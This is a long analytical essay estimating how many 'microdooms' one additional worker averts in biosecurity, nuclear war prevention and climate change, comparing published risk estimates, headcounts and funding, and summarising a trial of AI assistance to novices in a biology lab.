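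Work on protective equipment needs people who understand manufacturing and logistics. Snyder-Beattie favours stockpiling elastomeric respirators, reusable rubber-like masks that filter out about 99% of particles. They now cost up to $50 each, but Snyder-Beattie thinks the price could fall to $10 or less. A $10 respirator with a shelf life of 20 years would protect one person for 50 cents a year. At that price, philanthropists could spend about $300 million on 30 million respirators for the people who keep power and water running.

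That sum would pay for 3,000 worker-years. Suppose that the masks removed 1% of the risk during their 20 years in storage, and that a fifth of Ord's 1 in 30 risk falls in that period. The project would then avert 67 microdooms, or 0.02 per worker-year, about 17 times as many as the $25 billion estimate implies. The 1% is an invented figure, and the price excludes the staff needed to deliver the masks. But a cheap project aimed at the worst cases could reduce the risk only slightly and still avert more microdooms per worker-year than a general improvement in health systems.

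Protection against airborne microbes indoors is another gap. Ultraviolet lamps can kill them, and so can vapour from propylene glycol, a chemical used in stage smoke machines. American industry already makes enough propylene glycol to treat all of the country's industrial floorspace and much of its housing. Engineers would still have to test these methods and work out how to install the equipment quickly.

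Policy staff try to stop anyone from making the pathogen. They might work on rules that require companies to check who is ordering synthetic DNA, or on limits to what AI models will help with. Some of these projects have almost no staff. About ten people work full-time on policy for mirror bacteria, so one more would increase that effort by about a tenth. Mirror bacteria are hypothetical microbes built from mirror images of life's normal molecules. Many immune systems might fail to recognise them, and in December 2024 a group of 38 scientists warned against creating them. Millett and Snyder-Beattie wrote in 2017 that the office supporting the international treaty against biological weapons had three staff and cost less than $1 million a year, while its counterpart for chemical weapons had more than 450 posts.

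Converting dollars to workers can also give the wrong value for a worker. It treats a worker as $100,000 of spending, but someone who persuades a government to buy masks directs far more. According to the 2026 forum post, people are the field's main constraint. If that is right, an able organiser is worth much more than their salary, and another donation of the same size is worth less.

### Is the work unusually tractable?

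80,000 Hours thinks that biological risk is easier to work on than AI risk. Medicine and public health are mature sciences, and experts disagree less about what would help. Masks and filters also work against pathogens that nobody has seen before. The 1% figure in the 2017 paper was based on the assumption that attackers would design around medicine. They would find it much harder to design around a physical barrier, which is a reason to be somewhat less pessimistic than that figure.

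*If you're agentic work in biosecurity* makes the strongest claim. It reports an estimate that protective equipment, safer buildings, detection and medical countermeasures could remove almost 95% of the risk, but gives no source or calculation. Even if the figure is right, it describes all four measures working at full scale, and one more worker would contribute only a small part of that. Lewis was more cautious and judged the problem "moderately tractable", with many ways to lower the risk a little and no easy single solution.

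Nobody has tested the full plan in a severe pandemic. For it to work, essential workers would have to receive masks in time, wear them properly for months and be willing to leave home. Mirror bacteria could be even harder to protect against, because they might persist in soil and outdoor air, so people would need protection almost everywhere. The most optimistic arguments also tend to come from people who are recruiting for the field. They may be right, but a newcomer should probably expect less than they do.

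Snyder-Beattie puts the chance of extinction from a biological catastrophe at 1% to 3% "in our lifetimes", and argues that neglectedness and tractability could make up for the larger risk from AI even if that risk were 30%. A 30% risk is 10 to 30 times as large, but AI safety has about seven times as many workers (1,100, against 160 biosecurity specialists). By the formula, for the next worker to be equally valuable in both fields, doubling the effort in biosecurity would have to remove 1.5 to 4.4 times as large a share of the risk as doubling it in AI safety. That seems possible, but only if 160 is the right headcount. 80,000 Hours, which gives more weight to the size of the wider biosecurity field, considers pandemics somewhat less pressing than AI, though "probably not massively" so.

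Extra work can also do harm. Researchers who look for unknown biological dangers can give someone the idea of exploiting them by publishing a warning. 80,000 Hours counts the discovery of the danger from mirror bacteria among the field's biggest recent successes, but warns that such research needs careful handling. A worker with poor judgement could do more damage in this research than in delivering masks.

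### Does AI make the risk larger?

AI could raise the risk by helping people do biology they could not manage alone. Researchers at SecureBio and the Center for AI Safety found that AI models outscored most expert virologists on a test about complex laboratory procedures. But laboratory work also takes practical skill, which a written test does not measure.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial in a real laboratory. The researchers recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and gave them up to 39 four-hour sessions to attempt five tasks that together modelled the production of a virus. They let 77 participants use the internet and leading AI models with safety filters switched off, while the other 76 had only the internet. Nobody taught either group how to do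 the tasks.

The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). This is the opposite of what people worried about AI would expect, but the difference was not statistically significant.

However, only nine people succeeded, so the trial could easily have missed a moderate effect. The 95% confidence interval for the AI group's success rate runs from about a quarter of the internet group's rate to 2.6 times that rate. The AI group did better on four of the five tasks, and for 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked, more people in the AI group reached the step. In an analysis devised after the trial, Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks and estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical one by 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. This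 estimate is suggestive, but the range includes no benefit, so it doesn't establish that AI helped. Participants with AI also became less convinced over time that it was useful, and both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

Suppose novices accounted for a fifth of Ord's 1 in 30, and AI multiplied their chance of success by 1.4. The total risk would rise from 3.3% to 3.6%, and the value of one more biosecurity worker would rise in the same proportion. With a multiplier of 2.6, the risk would be 4.4%. Either change is small compared with the hundredfold gap between the superforecasters' estimate and the biorisk experts'. Ord's figure covers a whole century and presumably already allows for better technology, so adding AI's effect may count some of it twice.

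The trial may understate what AI can do now, because developers have released much stronger models since the summer of 2025. However, its participants had a fully equipped laboratory and could request materials from an inventory. A terrorist would have to obtain both the laboratory and the materials without being caught. An attack also requires planning, and GovAI's *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* considers how future AI might help with that too. It combines past cases, a forecasting survey and expert interviews in a model that splits bioterrorism into stages, since help with one stage matters less if the attacker fails at another.

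Undergraduates may be the wrong people to study if the concern is extinction. For now, AI tools for designing biological molecules mostly help people who are already highly skilled. The Soviet biological weapons programme employed tens of thousands of people, and Snyder-Beattie agrees that AI might eventually allow a few dozen to do comparable work. A state or well-funded group with that help would probably be more likely than a lone beginner to produce something that threatened everyone, and a trial of novices provides very little evidence about how much AI would help such an organisation.

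## What would one more person do about nuclear war?

Nuclear weapons have existed since 1945, so estimates of nuclear risk can draw on some history, but that history covers only the early steps toward an existential catastrophe. Someone would have to detonate a weapon, the war would have to escalate, smoke from burning cities would have to ruin harvests around the world, and the survivors would have to fail to rebuild. There is less evidence about each successive step, and two published estimates for the last one differ by a factor of about 20,000.

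### From one detonation to a lasting collapse

The chance of a detonation has the most evidence behind it. Nuclear attacks occurred in one of the 79 years from 1945 to 2023, a rate of 1.3% a year. 80,000 Hours' *Nuclear weapons* collects eight estimates made since 2000. They range from 0.28% to 2.2% a year, partly because some cover any attack and others only larger wars. Rethink Priorities' *How likely is a nuclear exchange between the US and Russia* combines history, expert opinion and forecasts to estimate a 1.1% chance per year of any nuclear war and a 0.38% chance of one between the United States and Russia.

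Near misses are hard to turn into estimates of the risk of nuclear war. In January 1995, Russian radar operators mistook a rocket studying the aurora for an American missile, because Russia had received advance notice of the launch but had not passed it on to them. The false alarm reached President Boris Yeltsin, who decided not to retaliate. Nobody knows whether the chance of a Russian nuclear strike that day was one in ten or one in ten thousand.

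There is no historical record of how a nuclear war escalates, because only one country had nuclear weapons when they were used in 1945. In early 2024, Metaculus forecasters estimated that if a nuclear detonation killed anyone before 2050, there would be a 39% chance of more than 100 detonations by that date and an 11% chance of more than 1,000. The choice of targets matters as much as the number of detonations, because cities contain far more fuel for fires than the farmland around most missile silos. The chance that Russia would target American cities if it used nuclear weapons against the United States is close to a pure guess. Luisa Rodriguez, who wrote Rethink Priorities' series on nuclear war, put it between 7% and 81%.

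### Would the harvests fail?

A nuclear winter would follow only if soot from the fires rose above the rain clouds and blocked sunlight for years. Researchers disagree about how likely this is. 80,000 Hours found nine published papers that estimate the cooling, and six of them have the climate scientists Alan Robock or Brian Toon among their authors. In their models, a war in which India and Pakistan detonate 100 small warheads cools the Earth by 1 to 2°C for three to ten years. A team at Los Alamos, the American weapons laboratory, modelled the same war and found cooling of 0.5°C at most, mainly near the poles.

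Both sides have possible motives for bias. The US energy and defence departments paid for the Los Alamos work, while critics of Robock and Toon point to the two scientists' belief that fear of nuclear winter keeps the world safe. Swedish Physicians against Nuclear Weapons funded another paper that broadly supports Robock and Toon.

Whether a global food shortage is possible can depend on which team is right. Vasco Grilo, a writer on the Effective Altruism Forum, adjusted both teams' results to a common measure and found that Toon's implied 68 times as much soot per kiloton of explosive power as Los Alamos's. Grilo also estimated that the world would produce too little food for everyone once about 84 million tonnes of soot reached the stratosphere. Assuming Grilo's average warhead, that would take about 320 detonations on cities with Toon's figure and about 22,000 with the Los Alamos figure,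 which is nearly twice the number of warheads that exist.

The threshold of 84 million tonnes comes from a 2022 crop-modelling study by Xia and colleagues. It assumes that countries share food equally, people eat the grain now fed to livestock, and households waste nothing. If international trade stopped, people could run short of food with only about 10 million tonnes.

Rodriguez expected a war between the United States and Russia to produce about 31 million tonnes of soot, with a 90% confidence interval of 14 to 68 million, because each side would mostly attack the other's nuclear forces. Even so, she estimated that 5.5 billion people would starve, compared with 30 to 75 million killed directly. Both amounts of soot could be right if most of those deaths came from food failing to reach people. However, she assumed for this calculation that the nuclear winter research was correct, and she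 called her estimate of deaths extremely speculative. Carl Shulman, Thornley's co-author, expects less soot and more successful emergency measures, but still puts the expected deaths in the billions.

One more researcher could usefully run small field trials that grow crops under simulated nuclear-winter conditions, as *Nuclear war, nuclear winter and the food system* suggests. The results would replace some of the assumptions about what survives the cold, though they would not settle how much soot burning cities would produce.

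### Would civilisation recover?

Rodriguez also studied whether a collapse of civilisation would lead to extinction. In one of her cases, 90% of people die, much of the infrastructure is destroyed and the climate cools severely. She still considers extinction very unlikely, since many of the 800 million survivors could live on stored food at first, and later by fishing or by farming where the climate allowed. Her best guess is that the number of survivors would have to fall to somewhere between 80,000 and 8,000 before extinction became more likely than not.

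Part of her argument is that humanity would die out only if every scattered group of survivors did. If 8 million survivors lived in 800 groups of 10,000, and each group independently had a 99% chance of dying out, the chance that all of them did would be 0.99⁸⁰⁰, or about 1 in 3,000. A decade of cold would make their fates less independent, but conditions would vary a lot between regions, and parts of the Southern Hemisphere might still be able to farm.

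Rodriguez considered only extinction within about a generation. She left out centuries of stagnation, a permanent dictatorship and a second catastrophe that strikes while survivors are weak. These are ways a nuclear war could be existential without killing everyone directly, and hardly any evidence supports them.

### One in a thousand, or six in a trillion?

Grilo estimated the yearly risk of human extinction from nuclear war between 2025 and 2050 by multiplying three numbers:

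| Link | Grilo's value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly chance of a nuclear detonation in war | 1.31% | Metaculus forecast of 29% before 2050 |
| Chance that the world then produces too little food | 4.22% | Simulation from forecasts of the war's size and targets, plus the soot estimates |
| Chance that the shortage causes extinction | 1 in a million | A mammal species typically lasts a million years |

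The product is 0.0131 × 0.0422 × 10⁻⁶ ≈ 5.5 × 10⁻¹⁰, or about 1 in 1.8 billion a year.

Grilo then combined this with a prior, meaning an estimate made before considering nuclear weapons in particular. The death tolls of past wars led Grilo to a yearly chance of 6.36 × 10⁻¹⁴ that a war of any kind would kill everyone. The geometric mean of the two figures, which is the square root of their product, is

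√(6.36 × 10⁻¹⁴ × 5.53 × 10⁻¹⁰) ≈ 5.9 × 10⁻¹²

or about 6 in a trillion a year. Toby Ord's existential risk of 1 in 1,000 per century comes to about 1 in 100,000 a year, which is 1.7 million times higher.

The two nevertheless agree on the chance of a severe nuclear war. Grilo's first two inputs imply about a 5% chance per century of a war that leaves the world short of food, and Ord gives a full-scale nuclear war the same 5%. The factor of 20,000 comes from the next step, where Ord's figures imply a 2% chance that such a war permanently destroys humanity's potential and Grilo gives a one-in-a-million chance that it causes extinction. Averaging with the prior lowers Grilo's estimate by a further factor of 93.

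The one-in-a-million estimate is hard to defend. A commenter objected that it rests on how long mammal species last in general, about a million years, while the calculation needs their chance of surviving a severe food shortage. Grilo replied that humans are normally much safer than other mammals, and that a shortage would raise their risk to that of a typical mammal. Luke Oman, a co-author of a 2007 paper on nuclear winter, guessed 0.001% to 0.01% for a war that produced 150 million tonnes of soot. That is 10 to 100 times Grilo's figure, though for a considerably worse famine.

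The averaging is also questionable. Someone who thought the calculation and the prior equally likely to give the true probability should use the ordinary average of the two, 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁰, which is 47 times Grilo's result. Someone who gave even a 1% chance to Ord's estimate must put the yearly risk at 1 in 10 million or more, about 17,000 times Grilo's. Ord's estimate may still be too high, as Shulman believes, and the 2% is also a judgement. But a probability as low as 6 in a trillion is very difficult to justify for something so poorly understood.

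### How much of the gap is a matter of definition?

Some of the gap exists because Ord counts every permanent loss of humanity's potential, while Grilo counts only extinction. Even if only one in a hundred of the nuclear catastrophes Ord has in mind were extinctions, his estimate would still be 17,000 times Grilo's. The superforecasters in the 2022 tournament also estimated only extinction, and their 0.01% chance by 2050, converted to a yearly rate, is about 600,000 times Grilo's. Most of the gap therefore seems to be real disagreement about the risk.

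The definition still affects how important nuclear work is. Shulman agrees with Grilo that nuclear war is a minor direct threat of extinction, but argues that most of the existential risk is indirect. A war that wrecked the NATO countries and Russia might leave a dictatorship to build the first very powerful AI, or lead governments to release stockpiled biological weapons. Grilo replies that researchers have barely studied how likely a permanent dictatorship of this kind is, and would not be surprised if the chance of nuclear war leading to one through AI this century were below 1 in 100 million.

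80,000 Hours' older profile, *Nuclear war*, put the direct existential risk below 0.01% and the indirect risk about ten times higher. The current profile gives a single figure of around 0.01%. According to a comment on *Nuclear weapons problem profile*, some other published estimates also include partial losses of future value, such as slightly worse values becoming locked into AI.

Even if nuclear war is very unlikely to cause extinction, its expected death toll can be very large. Another estimate on the same page puts average yearly deaths from nuclear winter at 7.3 per million people, or about 59,000 a year worldwide. That average combines many years with no deaths and a small chance of a year with billions.

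### Who is already working to prevent it?

Private funding is small and has been unstable. *What will be the level of philanthropic funding for nuclear issues*, a forecasting question, lists $83.7 million for 2018 and $27.2 million for 2021. These totals come from a database of peace and security grants that defines nuclear issues so loosely that its largest nuclear grant paid for storing spent nuclear fuel in Maryland.

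The MacArthur Foundation, which had been the largest private funder of nuclear security work, announced a final programme in early 2021 and planned to end its funding in 2023, according to Inside Philanthropy's *How MacArthur Is Winding Down 40 Years of Nuclear Security Funding*. In *The Changing Landscape of Nuclear Security Philanthropy*, Toma (2022) expected this to leave a gap of about $5 million a year after allowing for new donors. Founders Pledge, a charity that advises donors, estimated that private funding averaged $47 million a year between 2014 and 2020. 80,000 Hours now puts it at around $30 million a year.

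The largest remaining private funder is Carnegie Corporation of New York, a foundation that leads a group of donors including Founders Pledge. In April 2025, the group announced commitments of about $10 million. Carnegie's *$8.2 Million in Grants to Reduce Nuclear Dangers Awarded by Carnegie Corporation* (2026) lists awards of $300,000 to $800,000 each for 20 organisations, eight of which applied through the group's call for proposals.

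A headcount of independent specialists is harder to find. At $100,000 per worker per year, $30 million would pay for 300 people for a year, or fewer if much of it goes to offices and other costs.

Governments spend far more. In its older profile, 80,000 Hours guessed that efforts to prevent nuclear war probably cost $10 billion a year or more worldwide. It reduced this to between $1 billion and $10 billion because much of the work protected only one country or gave it an advantage over others. The current profile's adjusted figure is around $1 billion. At the same $100,000 per worker, $1 billion is equivalent to 10,000 people and $10 billion to 100,000.

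The table uses the same formula as for AI and engineered pandemics, again with 5% of the risk removed by each doubling of effort over a career. It shows how many microdooms one more career would avert:

| Chance of catastrophe from nuclear war | 300 independent specialists | 10,000 workers, adjusted official effort included | 100,000 workers, official effort counted in full |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55% (nuclear experts, extinction) | 1.3 | 0.04 | 0.004 |
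| 0.1% (Ord) | 0.24 | 0.007 | 0.0007 |
| 0.01% (80,000 Hours) | 0.02 | 0.0007 | 0.00007 |

Counting diplomats, military staff and other officials as part of the existing workforce reduces the value of one more worker by a factor of 33 or 333. Using Grilo's risk estimate, extended to a century, would divide the values in Ord's row by 1.7 million.

Which of the three headcounts to use depends on the job. As in biosecurity, the specialist headcount suits only work that the wider effort leaves undone. Governments are unlikely to pay people to lobby against their own weapons programmes, for example. Carnegie is also giving the US National Academy of Sciences $350,000 for unofficial talks between American and Russian experts, which may be able to continue when official relations are bad.

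On the other hand, counting every official as a contributor may be too generous. A missile officer might help deter an attack but also take part in a mistaken launch. Some official work makes one country safer by making its rivals feel less safe, and counting the people who do it treats that work as progress against the global risk.

### What would an extra grant or worker achieve?

The Centre for Exploratory Altruism Research (CEARCH), which looks for cost-effective causes, estimated that each dollar spent on lobbying for limits on nuclear arsenals removes a fraction 9 × 10⁻¹⁰ of nuclear risk. At that rate, a worker-year costing $100,000 would remove about 1/11,000 of the risk. If that reduction applied to all of Ord's estimated nuclear risk for the century, it would equal 0.09 microdooms, or 2.7 over a 30-year career. That is 11 times the table's result for a field of 300 people.

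CEARCH expected its estimate to fall after deeper research. Rough comparisons of many causes tend to put overestimated ones at the top. Grilo guessed that the true effect was only 1% of CEARCH's estimate, which would reduce the figure for the career to 0.027 microdooms. Both results also assume a lasting effect. If a successful campaign lowered the risk for only ten years of the century, they would be about ten times too high.

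Evaluating particular policies still involves guesswork. Shulman and Thornley list several, such as taking American land-based missiles off hair-trigger alert and improving international inspections, and expect their nuclear proposals to cost less than $10 billion over a decade. They estimate the benefit only for a larger package that also covers pandemics and AI, and note that experts disagree about the effects of the nuclear measures.

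### Who gets the credit for a treaty?

New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear warheads, shows why it is hard to credit one person with a policy's effect. In 2020 the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit, made recommendations to the Biden administration, which later adopted some of them, including an extension of New START. An analyst who had worked on the recommendations could claim some credit for the extension. But the administration might have extended the treaty without outside advice, and Russia also had to agree.

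The benefit was also temporary, because New START, which limited each side to 1,550 deployed warheads, was due to expire in February 2026 and had no provision for another extension. A replacement would have needed support from two-thirds of the US Senate, which 80,000 Hours thought unlikely. The number of warheads that countries keep for possible use has been growing since about 2017, and China more than doubled its arsenal between 2020 and 2024, to about 500.

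It isn't obvious whether this makes a newcomer more or less valuable. When the risk is higher, the same percentage reduction does more good, but a newcomer can achieve less if governments are unwilling to negotiate.

Policy work also tends to achieve either a great deal or nothing. Suppose a new treaty would remove 5% of Ord's risk, or 50 microdooms, and one more adviser raised the chance of agreement by 1 in 10,000. The adviser's expected contribution would be 0.005 microdooms, though the work would almost certainly make no difference. Nobody could detect such a small change in the chance of a treaty. Ten years without a nuclear war wouldn't show that the adviser had helped either, since that outcome already has about a 90% chance at a yearly risk of 1.1%.

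Some policies could raise the risk of nuclear war. Missile defences might save cities, but a country that expected to survive retaliation might be more willing to strike first. An engineer who improved the defences could therefore reduce the harm from an attack while making one more likely.

Even in a well-known case where one person seems to have prevented disaster, it is unclear how much difference that person made. During the Cuban Missile Crisis in 1962, a Soviet submarine lost radio contact, and its captain, who thought war might have begun, wanted to fire a nuclear torpedo. Vasili Arkhipov, the flotilla's chief of staff, happened to be on board and refused to authorise it. How much Arkhipov reduced the risk depends on whether another officer in his place would have refused, and on whether one torpedo would have started a full-scale war.

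## What would one more person do about climate change?

Climate change will probably cause millions of deaths this century. The World Health Organization projects 250,000 extra deaths a year between 2030 and 2050. One study, which counts only deaths linked to heat, estimates 83 million extra deaths by 2100 if the world warms by 4.1°C and 9 million if it warms by 2.4°C. The other three risks have no projections as detailed as these.

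Even so, climate change usually comes last of the four when researchers estimate what one more worker would achieve. Most of them think it very unlikely to permanently destroy humanity's potential, and it already attracts far more money and labour than the other risks. For much the same reasons, 80,000 Hours' *Updates to our problem rankings of factory farming, climate change, and more* (2024) moved it from the top category to the one that includes global health.

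### Could warming alone end civilisation?

The outlook has improved. In 2014, projected warming by 2100 was about 3.9°C above pre-industrial levels under the policies then in place. By 2024 the projection had fallen to about 2.7°C, or 2.1°C if governments kept their pledges. 80,000 Hours reported these figures shortly before the US election of November 2024, and warned that a victory for Donald Trump could stall some of the progress.

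John Halstead's *Climate Change & Longtermism* (2022) also gives 2.7°C as the most likely warming, with about a 5% chance of 4°C. Halstead now puts the chance of 6°C well below 1%, though it once seemed to be above 10%. If people burned all recoverable fossil fuels, the most likely warming would be 7°C, with a one in six chance of more than 9.5°C.

80,000 Hours' *Climate change* considers an even hotter case, in which the clouds that shade much of the ocean break up and total warming reaches about 13°C. Outdoor work would be impossible for most of the year in the tropics and for about half the year in regions that are now temperate. One expert's best guess was that drought and failed harvests would kill hundreds of millions of people. But much of the land would still be cool enough to live on, and people could grow food in many places. Even if all the polar ice melted and the sea rose by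 80 metres, most land would stay above water.

From this, 80,000 Hours guesses that the chance of climate change directly causing extinction is below 1 in a million. Halstead built several models of the direct risk and struggled to get an estimate above 1 in 100,000 from any of them.

Both rely heavily on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that reviews climate science, but the probabilities are their own. 80,000 Hours says that nothing in the IPCC's latest full assessment suggests that civilisation will be destroyed, even allowing for unknown unknowns. But the IPCC passage it cites on unknown unknowns covers only climate sensitivity, the amount of warming a given rise in carbon dioxide eventually causes, and not how badly societies might cope. Halstead also agreed with a reader that the IPCC's models leave out many specific tipping points, thresholds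 beyond which a change such as the loss of an ice sheet becomes hard to stop.

The low estimates are less independent than they look. Toby Ord's figure of 1 in 1,000 rests partly on unpublished research by Halstead, according to *What “longtermism” gets wrong about climate change* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2022). Halstead also commented on 80,000 Hours' article before it was published.

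### Do researchers neglect the worst cases?

The main challenge to these estimates is *Climate Endgame* (Kemp, Xu and colleagues, 2022), which argues that scientists have barely studied how climate change could cause a global catastrophe. IPCC reports discuss warming of at least 3°C less often than its likelihood would justify. Of 2,143 papers on climate and health, only 189 discussed more extreme effects or wider crises such as famine and conflict. None of the IPCC's 14 special reports was about catastrophic climate change.

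They also give reasons to think that the damage could rise steeply with temperature. For example, the yearly chance that the top four maize-producing regions lose more than a tenth of their output rises from 7% at 2°C of warming to 86% at 4°C.

They cite an 18% chance that a doubling of carbon dioxide would eventually warm the world by more than 4.5°C, which may also be too high. The main calculation in a 2020 assessment, which they also cite, gives only a 5% chance of more than 4.7°C, although less favourable assumptions widen its range.

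Kemp and colleagues don't estimate the probability of extinction, so their paper doesn't directly contradict Halstead's numbers. It does suggest that those numbers are based on little research.

Burgess, Pielke and Ritchie reply in *Catastrophic climate risks should be neither understated nor overstated* (2022) that researchers already pay too much attention to extreme cases. About half of the mentions of emissions scenarios in recent IPCC reports on climate impacts refer to the highest-emission pathways, which many experts now consider implausible. A more realistic high-end scenario leads to 2.1 to 3.5°C of warming. Studies suggest that this much warming would make the world economy about 2% to 15% smaller in 2100 than it would otherwise be, but that average income would still more than double in most countries, even under pessimistic assumptions about growth.

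In *Reply to Burgess et al* (2022), Kemp and colleagues object that counting emissions scenarios doesn't measure how well researchers have studied catastrophe. Even moderate emissions could produce extreme warming if the climate proved unusually sensitive, and moderate warming could do extreme damage if societies were fragile. Both sides may be right about the literature, since a paper can assume very high emissions without examining whether famine or war would follow.

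Kemp and colleagues describe five levels at which disaster could arise: emissions, the climate's response, the impacts, the fragility of societies, and how people react. They calculate that if each level has a 99% chance of avoiding catastrophe, the chance that at least one fails is 1 − 0.99⁵, or about 5%.

The result depends almost entirely on the 99%, which is only an illustration. If each level were 99.99% safe, the chance would be 0.05%. Kemp and colleagues note that the levels are not really independent, but this can't make the 5% much worse. With a 1% chance of failure at each level, the chance that at least one fails can never exceed 5%, and it would be lower if the failures tended to happen together. (Several simultaneous failures would of course do more damage than one.)

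Hilton, who wrote 80,000 Hours' climate article, argues instead that many unlikely things would all have to happen before climate change caused an existential catastrophe. If three such things were needed and each had a 1% chance given the ones before it, the chance of all three would be 1 in a million. This view seems closer to the truth for extinction, because even very high emissions would not kill everyone unless the climate responded strongly and people also failed to adapt. Fewer things would have to go wrong for a global catastrophe, which Kemp and colleagues define as the loss of a quarter of the world's population.

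### What if the danger comes through other risks?

Most of the existential risk from climate change is probably indirect. 80,000 Hours guesses that climate change adds about 1 in 10,000 to existential risk by making other catastrophes more likely, which is at least a hundred times its direct contribution.

Halstead's best guess for the indirect risk is 1 in 100,000, and Halstead struggled to get the model's estimate above 1 in 1,000. The most plausible route to a major war begins with failing harvests, which lead to civil conflict and then to war between states. This could happen between India and Pakistan, for example, but Halstead finds it hard to see climate change as an important cause of war between the United States and Russia or China. There is almost no research on several of the model's inputs.

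Climate change could also make it harder to recover from another catastrophe. Survivors of a nuclear war, for example, would have to farm in a less hospitable climate, and would have less energy for rebuilding if earlier generations had burned most of the accessible fossil fuel.

Even if these indirect effects are real, working on climate change may be a poor way to reduce them. Hilton puts the indirect existential risk from nuclear war at 1 in 1,000. Suppose climate change is responsible for 1% of that, or ten microdooms. Ending climate change would then avert ten microdooms by this route. People working on nuclear war could achieve the same by reducing the nuclear risk by 1%. If each doubling of effort removes 5% of the risk, this would take about 45 more careers in a field of 300 specialists, or about 1,500 if the field is equivalent to 10,000 workers. Halstead similarly thinks that working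 on relations between the major powers is a better way to prevent a war between them.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to climate work, which could reduce several risks at once. If climate change made every existential catastrophe 1% more likely, and Ord's total of 1 in 6 is right, it would add about 1,700 microdooms, 17 times what 80,000 Hours estimates. The totals for the other risks already include these microdooms, though. Reducing other risks can also have wider benefits. For instance, avoiding a war between great powers would make it easier for them to cooperate on emissions.

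80,000 Hours' climate article says that climate change is less than a tenth as likely as nuclear war to cause extinction. That fits Hilton's figure of 1 in 1,000 for nuclear war, but 80,000 Hours' current nuclear profile gives about 1 in 10,000, the same as its estimate for climate change. If both current figures are right, the two problems differ mainly in how much effort each already receives.

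### How much effort is there already?

80,000 Hours estimates that, as of 2024, philanthropists spend $6 billion to $10 billion a year on climate change and that climate finance of all kinds comes to about $1.6 trillion. Total climate finance was around $640 billion in 2019/20. The UK alone had an estimated 690,900 green jobs in 2023.

At 80,000 Hours' rate of $100,000 per worker, $1.6 trillion equals 16 million workers. The neglectedness scale described earlier ends at 0, the score for a million workers. If the scale continued, climate change would score about −2.4.

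Sixteen million workers is probably too many, because climate finance includes private investment, and a company that builds a wind farm for profit may not be trying to prevent a catastrophe. Counting only philanthropy gives at most 100,000, which is surely too few, because it leaves out every government official and most engineers.

The table uses the same formula as for the other risks, with 5% of the risk removed by each doubling of effort over a career. The results are so small that they are in millionths of a microdoom:

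| Chance of catastrophe from climate change | 100,000 workers (philanthropy only) | 16 million workers (all climate finance) |
|---|---|---|
| 5% (Kemp and colleagues' illustration) | 36,000 | 225 |
| 0.1% (Ord) | 720 | 4.5 |
| 0.01% (80,000 Hours, indirect) | 72 | 0.45 |
| 0.001% (Halstead, indirect) | 7 | 0.05 |

The first row counts the whole 5% as existential risk, which Kemp and colleagues do not claim. Even on that assumption, with 16 million workers, one more career would avert only about 0.0002 microdooms.

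The assumed 5% reduction per doubling is probably too low for climate change. The IPCC has called for three to six times the current funding, or about one and a half to two and a half doublings. That would presumably prevent far more than a tenth of the danger. Progress is also easier to measure than in the other fields, since anyone can check whether emissions are falling, and some policies have clearly worked. Emissions per person in the UK have fallen by a third since 2007. If each doubling removed half of the risk, every figure in the table would be ten times larger, but most would still be tiny.

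### Counting only extreme warming

Someone might object that hardly any of those 16 million people work on the extreme warming that could threaten civilisation. Suppose that extreme warming accounts for half of 80,000 Hours' 1 in 10,000, and that 200 people specialise in studying and preparing for it. Both numbers are invented. The value of one more career then depends on which risk goes with which headcount:

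| What the estimate covers | Risk | Workers | Millionths of a microdoom per added career |
|---|---|---|---|
| Climate change as a whole | 1 in 10,000 | 16 million | 0.45 |
| The whole risk, but only the specialists | 1 in 10,000 | 200 | 36,000 |
| Extreme warming, but only the specialists | 1 in 20,000 | 200 | 18,000 |
| Extreme warming, and everyone who makes it less likely | 1 in 20,000 | 16 million | 0.23 |
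| The part of extreme warming that only specialists can reduce | 1 in 1,000,000 | 200 | 360 |

The second row is wrong because it divides the whole problem among 200 people. The third row still overstates the value of a newcomer, although it uses a smaller risk as well as a smaller headcount. An engineer who makes solar panels cheaper lowers the chance of 6°C of warming as well as the chance of 3°C, so the headcount for extreme warming has to include nearly everyone who is cutting emissions. The fourth row includes them, and it gives half the value of the first row because it leaves out the benefit of preventing milder warming.

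The last row counts only the risk that the specialists alone can reduce, such as the danger that governments have no plan for a sudden failure of the monsoon. The example assumes this is a hundredth of the total climate risk. But only one in 80,000 climate workers is a specialist of this kind, so one more of them achieves 800 times as much as one more climate worker in general.

The climate specialist still averts only 0.00036 microdooms. 80,000 Hours estimates that nuclear and climate risk are equal, and by the same method one more independent nuclear specialist averts about 0.024 microdooms, or 67 times as much. And each doubling of research on extreme warming may reduce the danger by less than 5% if nobody acts on the findings.

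### Neglected jobs in a crowded field

The same reasoning applies to cutting emissions. Cars emit about four times as much as cement production, but according to 80,000 Hours electric cars get much more than four times the attention. If 40 times as many people worked on cars, one more person would achieve ten times as much on cement as on cars. 80,000 Hours also suggests working on carbon removal and geothermal energy from hot rock, though it isn't sure about geothermal because so few people have looked into it.

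Emissions are still rising outside Europe and North America, and poorer countries need more energy to raise living standards. New technology is particularly useful here because, if it is cheap, it can spread to those countries without a treaty. Germany's generous subsidies for solar power, for example, helped make solar modules 92% cheaper between 2000 and 2020, and buyers everywhere benefited.

Donations can be used in the same way. 80,000 Hours recommends a climate fund run by Founders Pledge, which Halstead helped to set up. It claims that a $10 donation to the fund could cut emissions by more than a person would by halving their own, which would save 2 to 10 tonnes a year. The donation would then cost less than $5 per tonne cut, compared with $100 or more for some popular methods.

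Policy work can be valuable because the field is so large. An adviser who persuaded governments and investors to redirect a thousandth of climate finance would move $1.6 billion a year, equivalent to 16,000 workers. If that money had been achieving nothing and then did as much good as average climate spending for the length of a career, the adviser would avert about 0.007 microdooms. This is 16,000 times the effect of an ordinary climate career, but less than a third of the figure for the nuclear specialist. The estimate also assumes that the adviser succeeds.

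Some niches have few workers for good reason. 80,000 Hours advises against work that could advance solar geoengineering, which would cool the Earth by reflecting sunlight. If a war or other disaster interrupted such a programme, temperatures could rise very quickly, and Kemp and colleagues regard this as the largest danger of solar geoengineering.

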